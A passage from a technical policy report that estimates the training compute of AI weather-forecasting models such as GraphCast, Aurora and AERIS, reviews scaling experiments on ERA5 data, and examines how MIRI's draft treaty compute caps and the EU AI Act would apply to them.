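Adding the backward passes triples this to 8.55 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The next 11,000 updates used forecasts of two to twelve steps, with 1,000 updates at each length, and the operations per update grew in proportion to the number of steps. Since 2 + 3 + … + 12 = 77, this stage took as much compute as 77,000 single-step updates, or 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The whole run therefore took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of it in the last 11,000 updates.

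GraphCast has only about 36 million weights, but it reuses them across the whole mesh, so each weight takes part in an average of some 400,000 multiplications per forward pass.

The hardware method gave 2.1 × 10²² for the same run, about twenty times as much. Dividing the operation count by the chip time shows what the chips were doing:

1.07 × 10²¹ FLOP ÷ (32 chips × 2,419,200 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per chip

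That is 5 per cent of a TPU v4's peak speed.

Part of the twentyfold gap comes from recomputation, which the operation count leaves out. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and GraphCast's took up too much memory to keep. Lam and colleagues therefore had the chips discard most of them and recompute them when needed, a technique called gradient checkpointing. This should add at most about one forward pass per update, which would raise the total by a third and so explains little of the gap. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count such recomputation.

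### Why the chips run so far below their peak

Transformers spend most of their time multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, which AI chips are built to do. GraphCast spends much of its time collecting short lists of numbers from the neighbours of each node. These lists are scattered across memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle while the data arrive.

Yu and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained five weather models on H100 chips and measured how much of the chip's peak speed each model used. Aurora, which is mostly a transformer, ran at 368 trillion FLOP per second, or 37.2 per cent of the peak. GraphCast ran at about 10 trillion, or 1.03 per cent. An hour of training on an H100 therefore involves 36 times as much arithmetic for Aurora as for GraphCast.

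Yu and colleagues measured 1 per cent of peak speed on an H100, while the count by Subramanian and colleagues implies 5 per cent on a TPU v4. The speeds themselves are close, at 10 trillion and 14 trillion FLOP per second. The H100's peak is 3.6 times higher, and a program limited by memory access gains little from faster arithmetic, so its percentage of peak falls on a faster chip. Since two groups reached similar speeds by different methods and on different hardware, the lower figure for GraphCast's training compute is probably right to within a factor of two.

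The measurements for the other three models need more interpretation:

| Model | Measured speed on an H100 (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of peak | Speed without the data-loading delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 368 | 37.2% | – |
| AIFS (ECMWF's own model) | 33.7 | 1.7% | – |
| GraphCast | 10.15 | 1.03% | – |
| Pangu-Weather | 3.25 | 0.33% | 33.5 |
| SFNO | 0.215 | 0.022% | 9.56 |

Pangu-Weather and SFNO look far less efficient than they are because the chips spent most of their time waiting for weather data to arrive from storage. When Yu and colleagues replaced the real data with artificial data, Pangu-Weather ran ten times faster and SFNO more than forty times faster. A weather snapshot is hundreds of megabytes, so slow storage can hold up a whole cluster. Subramanian and colleagues dealt with this by loading data while the chips were still computing the previous step.

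The percentages also depend on which peak speed is used. For AIFS, which uses 16-bit numbers, Yu and colleagues divided by an H100 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 989 trillion that the Commission uses in its own worked example. With the Commission's figure, AIFS would reach 3.4 per cent.

The usual assumptions about utilisation overestimate GraphCast's training compute. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs, and the Commission's two hardware examples assume 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, GraphCast's total would be 1.1 × 10²² operations, ten times the operation count, although the Commission asks for an error of no more than 30 per cent. At 30 per cent it would be 6.4 × 10²¹, still six times too high. Epoch AI notes that an estimate whose only unknown is utilisation should normally be labelled "Confident", meaning accurate to within a factor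 of three, but it bases this on the range of utilisation found among language models. GraphCast falls well outside that range, so a database that applied the rule to it would label a wrong estimate "Confident".

### Revised estimates for each model

Aurora's figure changes least. At 37.2 per cent of peak, its assumed 32 A100s would have performed about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in two and a half weeks. That percentage comes from a different chip, but a run by Subramanian and colleagues on 64 A100s provides a good check. They trained a plain Swin transformer with 1.24 billion parameters, nearly the size of Aurora, in 3.3 days, using 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP at about 40 per cent of peak. Aurora's run would have used 2.7 times as much chip time, which at the same rate gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

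Pangu-Weather is harder to pin down. At the speed it reached with artificial data, 3.4 per cent of peak, the hardware total shrinks from 1.3 × 10²³ to about 4.5 × 10²¹. An independent upper limit comes from the formula for transformers. The four networks have about 64 million parameters each, a snapshot becomes 521,280 tokens, and each network saw 342,000 snapshots a hundred times:

4 × 6 × 6.4 × 10⁷ × 521,280 × 3.42 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.7 × 10²² FLOP

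This is too high because many of the parameters are learned position values, which the network never multiplies by every token. The real figure should lie between the two.

FourCastNet's layer sizes give a rough estimate of its training compute. About 57 million weights act on each of the 16,200 tokens in a snapshot. At six operations per weight and token, one pass through the 54,020 training snapshots takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even a hundred passes would take only 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fortieth of the peak-speed total. This omits the Fourier layers, which add a little.

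No one has published a speed measurement that would settle the training compute of GenCast or FourCastNet 3. GenCast combines a mesh like GraphCast's with attention, so the range below covers speeds from 5 to 40 per cent of the hardware's peak. FourCastNet 3 relies on the same kind of spherical transforms as SFNO, and its estimate uses the speed SFNO reached with artificial data. It could easily be several times faster, since its developers designed it for large clusters.

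| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | Layer sizes and a hundred passes through the data |
| GenCast | 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²¹ | Chip time at 5 to 40% of peak |
| GraphCast | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Operation count |
| FourCastNet 3 | about 3 × 10²¹, very uncertain | Chip time at SFNO's speed |
| Aurora | about 6 × 10²¹ | Chip time at 37 to 40% of peak |
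| Pangu-Weather | 5 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²² | Chip time at 3.4% of peak; parameter formula |

The choice of method changes the ranking as well as the totals. GraphCast used more compute than Aurora if chips are assumed to run at peak speed, but counting operations gives Aurora about five times as much as GraphCast. An inspector who wants to avoid looking at a customer's data or code can use only chip-hours, which overstate compute most for the less efficient designs. Chip-hours are still useful as an upper limit, and all six models stay below 10²⁴ FLOP even if every chip ran at peak speed.

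### Experiments, failed runs and the making of ERA5

Developers usually train smaller versions, try different settings, and abandon runs that go wrong before they get a model right. The figures above don't include the compute used for this work.

Subramanian and colleagues gave an unusually full account of their computing time. Their main series of 15 models took about 4,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one of these chips running for an hour), and tests of different settings took roughly another 2,000. One of the better models in the series, with 204 million parameters, took about 190 GPU-hours, or 32 chips for six hours. The series and the tests together used about thirty times as much chip time as that single run. For the 1.24-billion-parameter model, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, the ratio is close to one. They didn't try a range of settings at that size because it would have taken too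 much computing time.

Yu and colleagues used more than 430,000 GPU-hours to compare the five models, which is more chip time than the 370,000 H100-hours used for one of the language models in the Commission's examples. If all of it was on H100s, the total at peak speed would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real amount must be lower, between 1.6 × 10²² FLOP if every run had been as slow as GraphCast's and 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP if every run had been as fast as Aurora's. This academic comparison probably used more compute than training any one of the five models.

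Most of this would not count under the Commission's rules. Developers can leave out evaluations, as well as exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. They must include fine-tuning when they add up the compute for the largest models, which for Aurora would mean adding the later stages for pollution, waves and high-resolution weather. If caps followed the same rules, a developer could use a lot of compute on experiments and still report a small final run. That seems reasonable for a limit on what goes into one model, but the reported figure would be a poor measure of how much hardware a weather laboratory needs.

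A similar question is whether to count the supercomputing used to produce ERA5, since every model in the table learned from it. The amount is unclear but probably large, as one per cent of what ECMWF's present supercomputer could perform in a year exceeds the estimate for Aurora. The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate their synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. Anyone can download ERA5, so on that reasoning its compute would not be added to each model's total. It would also make little sense to count the same supercomputing against every laboratory that uses the archive.

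### Next to language models

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 is a language model from xAI. Its training compute is about 80,000 times the estimate for Aurora and nearly 500,000 times the estimate for GraphCast. Companies publish little about their newest models, so the real record is probably higher.

Older language models are also far ahead. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's estimates, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure is rough, with a 90 per cent interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 is much firmer, because Meta published both the total and the numbers needed to check it. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

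6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the six weather models in the first table took a total of 4.6 × 10²³ operations, assuming the hardware ran at peak speed. Llama 3.1 took about eighty times as many, and Grok 4 about a thousand times as many.

Model size explains only part of the difference. The Commission lists seven language models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Aurora, with 1.3 billion parameters, falls within that size range but used between a thirteenth and a hundredth of the compute. Developers could train the language models on trillions of words, using many of them only once, while training a weather model soon requires repeating the same few decades of data.

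Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows about 3,000-fold in five years. The same increase would bring GraphCast's operation count to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the level at which the draft treaties would ban training.

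## Scaling experiments: how much compute a weather model can use

Developers of language models kept increasing their training compute because each increase lowered the error by a predictable amount. Weather models will reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaties, only if their developers have a similar reason to use more compute. To find out whether they do, several researchers in 2026 trained weather models of many sizes for different lengths of time. More compute improved the forecasts, but the largest runs began to memorise their training data, ERA5, at well below a thousandth of the proposed limit.

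### A scaling law for a plain weather model

Subramanian and colleagues trained 15 versions of their plain Swin transformer, with between 700,000 and 457 million parameters, on hourly ERA5 snapshots from 1979 to 2016. They then measured the average squared error of a six-hour forecast (the loss) on 2017 weather.

The formula for the training compute of language models also fits these runs closely:

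C ≈ 6 × N × 64,800 × S

N is the number of parameters and S is the number of snapshots the model processes, counting repeats. Each snapshot becomes 64,800 tokens, one for every patch of 4 × 4 grid points. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the number of snapshots. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a very small model can't learn much from its data and a very large one is trained on too little. Subramanian and colleagues looked for the best size at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget.

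Each point on such a curve would normally need its own training run, because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on a schedule designed for a run of a particular length. Subramanian and colleagues instead kept the rate constant until a model approached one of the budgets, then lowered it to zero over the last 5 per cent of the run and recorded the loss. To reach the next budget, they resumed training from the point before they had lowered the rate. This gave them 57 results from 15 models.

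Across the three orders of magnitude, the best choices followed power laws:

best model size ∝ C^0.584
best number of snapshots ∝ C^0.431
loss ∝ C^−0.217

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 3.8 times as large and train it on 2.7 times as many snapshots. This cuts the overall loss by 39 per cent. The loss falls by about 60 per cent for air pressure and geopotential, but by little more than a third for moisture, which varies over shorter distances.

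The model closest to the best size for a training budget of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP had 204 million parameters. After some rollout training, it matched GraphCast on 2020 weather for most variables but did worse on temperature near the ground. Its training used 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in all, about a thirteenth of GraphCast's estimated total. Efficiency gains like this move weather models further from a cap.

### Two larger runs that fell short

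Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether their law held beyond the range they had fitted. The law implied a model of 379 million parameters at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and one of 1.23 billion at 2.25 × 10²¹, and they trained models of almost exactly those sizes.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Snapshots processed | Passes through the training data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.76 million (calculated) | 2.3 | Within the fitted range |
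| 385 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.95 million | 5.9 | Missed the projected loss |
| 1.24 billion | 2.25 × 10²¹ | 4.6 million | 13.8 | Missed the projected loss |

A near-optimal model at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP had a loss of 0.0068. From that starting point, the law implies a loss of about 0.004 for the smaller test run and 0.0027 for the larger one. Both runs levelled off at around 0.005, though their loss on the training snapshots fell almost to the projected values. The models kept getting better at reproducing weather they had seen, but not at forecasting new weather. This is overfitting, which happens when a large network sees too few examples too many times.

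Subramanian and colleagues tried two standard remedies for overfitting on the largest model: randomly switching off a tenth of the network at each step, and pulling the weights towards zero. The gap between the losses on old and new weather narrowed, but the loss on new weather levelled off near 0.006, slightly worse than before, and they stopped the run early.

Two runs by one team are not conclusive, and the researchers say that further tuning might have helped. Their fits were also looser at the two highest budgets inside the range. Still, too little data is the most likely explanation, because the loss on the training snapshots kept falling as projected.

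Developers can train a small network on many more passes through the same data than a large one, because it has less capacity to memorise the data. GraphCast, with 37 million parameters, was trained on about 170 passes through its snapshots, and Pangu-Weather's networks, with about 64 million each, were still improving after 100 passes. But developers can't use unlimited compute this way, because a small network needs little compute per snapshot and eventually stops learning.

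### Five designs on the same data

Yu and colleagues compared five existing designs instead of one plain one. They retrained all five on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020, with the same variables, grid and six-hour step, and tested them on 2021 with a single measure of loss. For each design they fitted

loss = α × D^−β

where D is the amount of data the model has processed. A larger β means that the loss falls faster as training goes on.

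| Design | β | Reduction in loss from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2-fold |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9-fold |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7-fold |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3-fold |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 2.2-fold |

GraphCast had the lowest loss after training on 30 terabytes of data, and Aurora had the lowest after 100. Yu and colleagues concluded that developers with a limited budget should generally put extra compute into more data before a bigger model. Pangu-Weather's loss depended almost entirely on data.

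Yu and colleagues' experiments support training a model for longer, but not necessarily on a longer historical archive, because D in their formula counts all the data the model processes, including repeats. Their summary for general readers nonetheless recommends feeding a model more historical weather data. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the runs also went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GraphCast's total. A model trained that little has seen so few snapshots that nearly any extra one helps. The exponents therefore describe early training and are not a sound basis for predictions at 10²⁴ FLOP.

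The small budgets may also explain why the two teams divide extra compute differently. In the scaling law from Subramanian and colleagues, the best model size grows faster than the number of snapshots as compute increases. Most of the designs that Yu and colleagues tested were still undertrained, so they gained more from extra snapshots than from extra parameters.

They also disagree about whether a network should be wide or deep. Width is how many numbers the network keeps for each token, and depth is the number of layers. Yu and colleagues found that wide, shallow networks beat narrow, deep ones of similar size in all five designs. GraphCast and SFNO even worked well with a single layer in the middle. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that a six-hour change in the weather is close to linear. In the experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, width and depth were largely interchangeable,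 with a slight advantage for depth. Among their models with about 150 million parameters, one with 22 layers and a width of 768 had a loss of 0.0074, while one with 5 layers and a width of 1,536 had a loss of 0.0086.

The likely reason is that the teams worked at different scales. Yu and colleagues ran out of memory above a width of 512, while Subramanian and colleagues compared widths from 512 to 1,536 in this test. A 4 × 4 patch of their data holds 1,136 numbers (16 points times 71 variables). A network with a width of 128 has to compress these into 128 numbers, so widening it helps right away. Once the network is wide enough, extra layers become more useful. Subramanian and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but they didn't test it separately, and the designs differ in other ways.

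### Longer forecasts gain less

All these laws describe the error of a single six-hour step, but people use forecasts for several days ahead. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) used the same plain design and training method, ran the models forward for up to ten days on weather from 2018 to 2022, and refitted the relation between compute and error at each forecast length.

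Error fell most steeply with added compute for six-hour forecasts. The relation flattened as the forecasts grew longer, and by ten days the exponent was much closer to zero, so the same increase in compute reduced error by a smaller proportion. The power law also fitted less well at longer range, worst at around eight days. Results differed a good deal between variables, and the power law could fit the overall error well but fit particular variables poorly, such as the north–south wind near the ground.

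Some of this flattening is probably unavoidable, because a bigger network can't remove the errors that grow from the starting state. Some may come from the training, because these models were trained only to predict one step ahead. Kiefer and colleagues don't separate the two causes. They also scored single forecasts, and an ensemble's probabilities could keep improving after a single forecast has stopped getting more accurate. Their study is not an independent check on the one by Subramanian and colleagues, because Kiefer worked on both.

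Bodnar and colleagues report that the accuracy of their model, Aurora, on validation data improved by about 6 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. If that rate held, halving the error through size alone would take a model about a hundred billion times larger. This result is hard to compare with the other scaling laws because, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, Bodnar's team scaled by GPU time instead of FLOP and did not look for the best balance of model size and data. But it doesn't suggest that a much larger Aurora would be much better on the same data.

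### Worked example: the data for a run at the cap

The fitted laws give an estimate of how much weather a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would need. The 1.24-billion-parameter run used 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP and processed 4.6 million snapshots. A run at the cap would be 444 times larger, so the number of snapshots should grow by

444^0.431 ≈ 13.8

which gives 4.6 million × 13.8 ≈ 64 million. The same calculation for model size gives 1.24 billion × 444^0.584 ≈ 44 billion parameters.

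The 38 years of training data contain about 333,000 snapshots, so training on 64 million would mean going through them about 190 times. The law held when the models made two or three passes and failed at about six. If three passes are acceptable, the developer needs about 21 million different snapshots, 64 times as many as the training set contains. Allowing three passes is probably generous, because a network with 44 billion parameters can memorise far more than the ones that overfitted.

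| Training compute | Model size | Snapshots processed | Different snapshots needed | Equivalent length of hourly weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 44 billion | 64 million | 21 million | 2,400 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 170 billion | 170 million | 57 million | 6,500 years |

The estimate extends the scaling laws several hundredfold beyond the largest run tested, and it assumes a quarter-degree grid and a model that gives a single forecast. It could easily be several times too high or too low, but the gap between 38 years and 2,400 years is larger than that.

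The whole ERA5 archive, which goes back to 1940, is about 2.3 times as long as the training set. By the same law, training on all of it would raise the compute the data can support from about 6 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In practice the gain might be smaller, because GraphCast's developers found little benefit from the years before 1979.

*Other archives.* Bodnar and colleagues list ten datasets that they used to pretrain versions of Aurora. Together these hold 11 million time steps and 1,268 terabytes, about twelve times the size of the ERA5 portion. But many of the time steps describe the same days. About 6.7 million come from ECMWF ensemble forecasts that cover only three years and three pressure levels, and another 3 million come from reforecasts, which are new forecasts of past dates. Even if every terabyte were as useful as one from ERA5, twelve times the data would support about 2 ×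 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the cap.

*Simulated climates.* Physical models can produce as much simulated weather as their operators can pay for. Aurora's training data included two simulations of the years 1950 to 2014, each with 95,000 time steps. Bodnar and colleagues found that these simulations reduced errors for extreme values by up to 35 per cent. A developer would need over 200 such simulations to use 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and about 600 to use 10²⁵. Producing that many would be a large but possible project for a supercomputing centre. An AI model trained on them would also learn the simulator's faults, and simulations from one simulator may become repetitive too.

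Training on raw observations would avoid the errors that reanalysis adds, but it might not provide more data. ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day, which would come to 1.2 × 10¹³ over 40 years. The true count is lower because earlier decades had fewer satellites. The ERA5 training set already contains 2.5 × 10¹³ numbers, although a physical model filled in many of them.

Subramanian and colleagues recommend adding datasets from across the Earth sciences "and beyond", and training foundation models on several fields at once. Some groups are already combining different kinds of Earth data. Yu and colleagues based their Aurora training code on that of the Earth System Foundation Model, a 2026 project to bring mixed datasets into one forecasting framework. They also received funding from WeatherGenerator, another project in this area. This matters for an exemption because developers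 may find it easiest to get enough data for a very large run by training on more than weather.

### Finer grids and longer rollouts

The example holds the compute per snapshot constant for a given model size. Developers could also reach the cap by raising the compute per snapshot, most obviously with a finer grid. Forecasters have good reason to want a finer grid, because many storms are smaller than a 28 km grid cell.

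A grid with one point per square kilometre would have about 510 million points, nearly 500 times as many as the quarter-degree grid. With the same 4 × 4-point patches, each snapshot would become about 32 million tokens. A model with 1.24 billion parameters would then use about 8 × 10²² FLOP for one pass through 38 years of hourly snapshots. A model with 5 billion parameters would use about 10²⁴ FLOP in three passes through those 38 years, without needing thousands of years of weather data.

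But someone would first have to produce the kilometre-scale snapshots. Each halving of the grid spacing multiplies a physical model's arithmetic by about eight, so a model on a 1 km grid takes roughly 30,000 times as much computing as one on ERA5's 31 km grid. The 38 years of snapshots would fill about 48 petabytes. A developer could use a shorter period or a single region, but this would also reduce the training compute. The tenth-of-a-degree grid that Aurora's developers used for fine-tuning is more practical, but repeating the 1.24-billion-parameter run on it would take only about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

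Rollout training is another way to use more compute without more data. Training on a ten-day forecast takes about forty times the compute of training on a single step. If the 1.24-billion-parameter run had used ten-day forecasts throughout, it would have taken 9 × 10²² FLOP. Training on an ensemble of ten such forecasts would bring it to 9 × 10²³, just under the cap. Developers have little reason to use rollouts throughout training, because Subramanian and colleagues got most of the benefit by using them only in the last 5 per cent. If those rollouts were forty steps long, the run would take about three times the compute of training on single steps alone.

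Adding the ocean and land surface should take less compute than any of this. In a plain transformer, extra variables add inputs to each patch but don't change the number of tokens. Compute would rise mainly if the developer also enlarged the model to use them, or gave the ocean its own tokens. Coupled models could also supply some of the variety missing from the data, since the ocean changes over months and years.

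### Models built for supercomputers

Government laboratories have already built weather models that could approach the cap. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of diffusion models with 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters. The team ran them on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that is unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name.

Using 10,080 of the machine's nodes, the version with 40 billion parameters sustained 1.02 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and processed 50 snapshots per second. Hatanpää and colleagues train their models on 3 million snapshots, counting repeats, and they estimate that this would take about 15 hours at that speed. At 50 snapshots a second it comes to 60,000 seconds:

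1.02 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second × 60,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is more than half of the proposed limit and about a hundred times the estimate for Microsoft's Aurora. The figure is projected from a speed test, not a completed run. The version with 80 billion parameters, trained on the same number of snapshots, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceed the limit. At its record speed, the machine could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 27 hours.

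The AERIS models use so much compute partly because they treat every grid point as a separate token, while Subramanian and colleagues use patches of 16 points. That multiplies the compute for a given model size by 16. In a test with equal compute per snapshot, they got their best result with 4 × 4 patches (0.0074), and 2 × 2 patches were clearly worse (0.0083). Smaller patches might do better in longer runs, which they did not test.

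The AERIS developers also trained on ERA5, using only four snapshots a day from 1979 to 2018, or about 58,000 in total. Three million training snapshots therefore amount to about 51 passes through the data. Judging by the overfitting runs, a 40-billion-parameter model should have memorised the data long before the end. But a diffusion model's training examples get fresh random noise each time, so no input is exactly repeated, and this may delay overfitting. Subramanian and colleagues expect that such models might scale differently from theirs and leave the question to later work.

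Hatanpää and colleagues report that AERIS's medium-range forecasts are better than those of ECMWF's physical ensemble and competitive with GenCast's. By the parameter formula, training even the smallest AERIS model would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, at least eight times the estimate for GenCast. AERIS's clearest advantage is at longer range, where they report that it stays stable for 90 days, while GenCast becomes unstable after two weeks on the same grid. A developer who wants seasonal forecasts may therefore have a reason to train larger models even if the forecast for next week hardly improves.

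Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built a still larger model, ORBIT, with up to 113 billion parameters. Hatanpää and colleagues give its peak speed as 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a run would take about a week to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Its successor, ORBIT-2, is designed for downscaling, which means turning coarse weather maps into finer ones. ORBIT's parameter count and peak speed show that the hardware and software can handle a model of that size, but not that its forecasts improve enough to justify a week of training.

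## How treaty drafts and laws treat a large weather model

A weather model trained for a little over a week at ORBIT's peak speed would exceed the compute caps in both draft treaties that propose one. Its developer would probably have none of the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models. The treaty drafts start from the amount of compute and leave exceptions for later, whereas the European Commission starts from what a model can do and treats compute as one sign of that.

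### Limits on training in the MIRI draft

The fuller of the two treaty drafts is the one that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles with explanatory notes. Articles II and IV together set these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
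| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless there is a carve-out |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, unless there is a carve-out |

An international technical body would run the system under an Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

The band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP matters most for weather models. Before such a run starts, the developer has to submit the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then have to be at the training site in person and approve the run in writing. AERIS, at a projected 6 × 10²³ FLOP, falls in this band. A Chinese inspector would therefore have to approve a run at Argonne, a US government laboratory, and an American inspector would have to approve a comparable run at Huawei. The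 technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it found worrying abilities.

Inspectors could easily get access to a public dataset such as ERA5, but weather services might be less willing to share unpublished observations or the code of their operational systems.

Developers in this band may use only techniques on an approved list. In a separate post, MIRI explains that the list should exclude algorithms invented after the agreement takes effect. That would be a nuisance for weather modelers, who have tried Fourier transforms, spherical harmonics, triangular meshes and diffusion within a few years, but not for a developer who trains a standard transformer on more data. The technical body could add new weather methods to the list, but someone would have to persuade it each time.

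Scher and colleagues mean the limit on further training for powerful models that companies released before the agreement and that nobody can recall. But Article II treats any training of a pre-agreement model as further training, so the limit also covers the public versions of Aurora. With approval, a laboratory could train a new weather model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but it could not use even a third of that to improve Aurora.

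### What counts as a FLOP, and as a run

Under Article II, developers count operations either in the number format they used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total. The article does not give the conversion, but its unit of chip performance weights each operation by the length of the numbers, which would make one 32-bit operation count as two 16-bit ones. If more than two thirds of the operations in the AERIS projection were 32-bit, this weighting would put the run above 10²⁴ FLOP and into the ban. The European Commission counts 32-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

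The definition of a training run also covers large searches for the best settings, if they update a model's weights. The comparison of five weather models by Yu and colleagues used between 1.6 × 10²² and 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could treat it as a single run that needed approval, whereas the Commission does not count exploratory research.

Article II does not specify how to measure training compute, and the choice of method determines whether GraphCast reaches the level at which monitoring starts. Counting operations gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a ninth of that level. Multiplying chip time by peak speed gives 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, about twice that level. An inspector who sees only chip-hours has to assume a utilisation rate, and any rate above 47 per cent puts GraphCast over the threshold.

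Scher and colleagues assume in their example that chips run at 50 per cent of peak performance. By that estimate, GraphCast used 1.06 × 10²² FLOP and needs the approval of two governments. Aurora needs none because its estimate is 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, although it actually used about five times as much compute as GraphCast. GraphCast's developers would have the better legal argument, because the definition refers to operations and not to chip time, but they would have to open their code to prove it.

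### Whether the articles name weather or science

The articles mention climate modelling but not weather forecasting. Article VIII, which restricts AI research, permits and encourages "application-specific" work that does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, and it separately lists scientific discovery as an unrestricted application. A weather model easily fits this description. But Article VIII does not set how much compute a training run may use, so a laboratory could do permitted research and still break Article IV.

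The fourth paragraph of Article IV lets the technical body authorise exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band. Weather models would have to qualify under "other activities", and either the United States or China could veto the exception.

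Scher and colleagues write in the main text of their report that the agreement makes "explicit carve-outs" for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. However, the article itself only lets the technical body create carve-outs later, so a weather laboratory would have a good argument for an exemption but no right to one.

Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would apply to an unapproved weather run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Article XII lets states respond to attempts at superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and a military strike on a weather centre is unlikely. But the presumption would at least require the developer to prove that the model was harmless.

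Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad". It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring learning, planning or action, though they say it should not apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on today's methods alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by methods the ban didn't cover. Weather models fall under the draft because of this caution, and nothing in its articles or notes singles them out as dangerous.

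### The reasons for 10²² and 10²⁴

Both thresholds come from experience with language models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading ones in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ban a little below that level because, given current algorithms, they do not expect models trained with less compute to be dangerous. They set the monitored threshold at the equivalent of about a week on sixteen H100 chips, which hobbyists would not use by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless to them.

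MIRI explains in its post that scaling laws can't show how much compute would be dangerous, because they predict a model's error rather than what it can do, and hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI therefore describes the ban at 10²⁴ as a gamble that this much compute is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement begins.

MIRI also wants a margin for improvements in algorithms, because it imagines the agreement taking effect in one or two years. A training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars.

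This reasoning gives no estimate for a model trained on wind and temperature. MIRI's warning signs also come from general models. Companies can no longer rule out that their systems would help novices make biological weapons, and there are anecdotes of AI speeding up AI research. Nobody has proved what a very large weather model could do, so the argument from uncertainty can be stretched to cover one, but then it applies to every neural network. For a cap meant to prevent extinction, it is defensible to cover everything first and make exceptions afterwards, provided the exceptions come quickly.

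The thresholds can also change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. If the technical body lowered the ban threshold by a factor of three each year, the pace of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, it would reach Aurora's 6 × 10²¹ FLOP in under five years. The draft's restrictions on research should slow algorithmic progress, so the threshold would probably fall more slowly.

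### The sixteen-chip limit

Article V may be a bigger problem for weather centres than the limits on training. It requires any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the speed of one Nvidia H100, so the limit is about 50 of the older A100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

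By this measure, the 32 chips that trained GraphCast count as only 9 H100-equivalents, and the 32 assumed for Aurora count as 10. But the limit applies to all the chips at a site or on the same fast network. The data centres of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei would come under monitoring because of their other work, so the weather teams there might notice little change.

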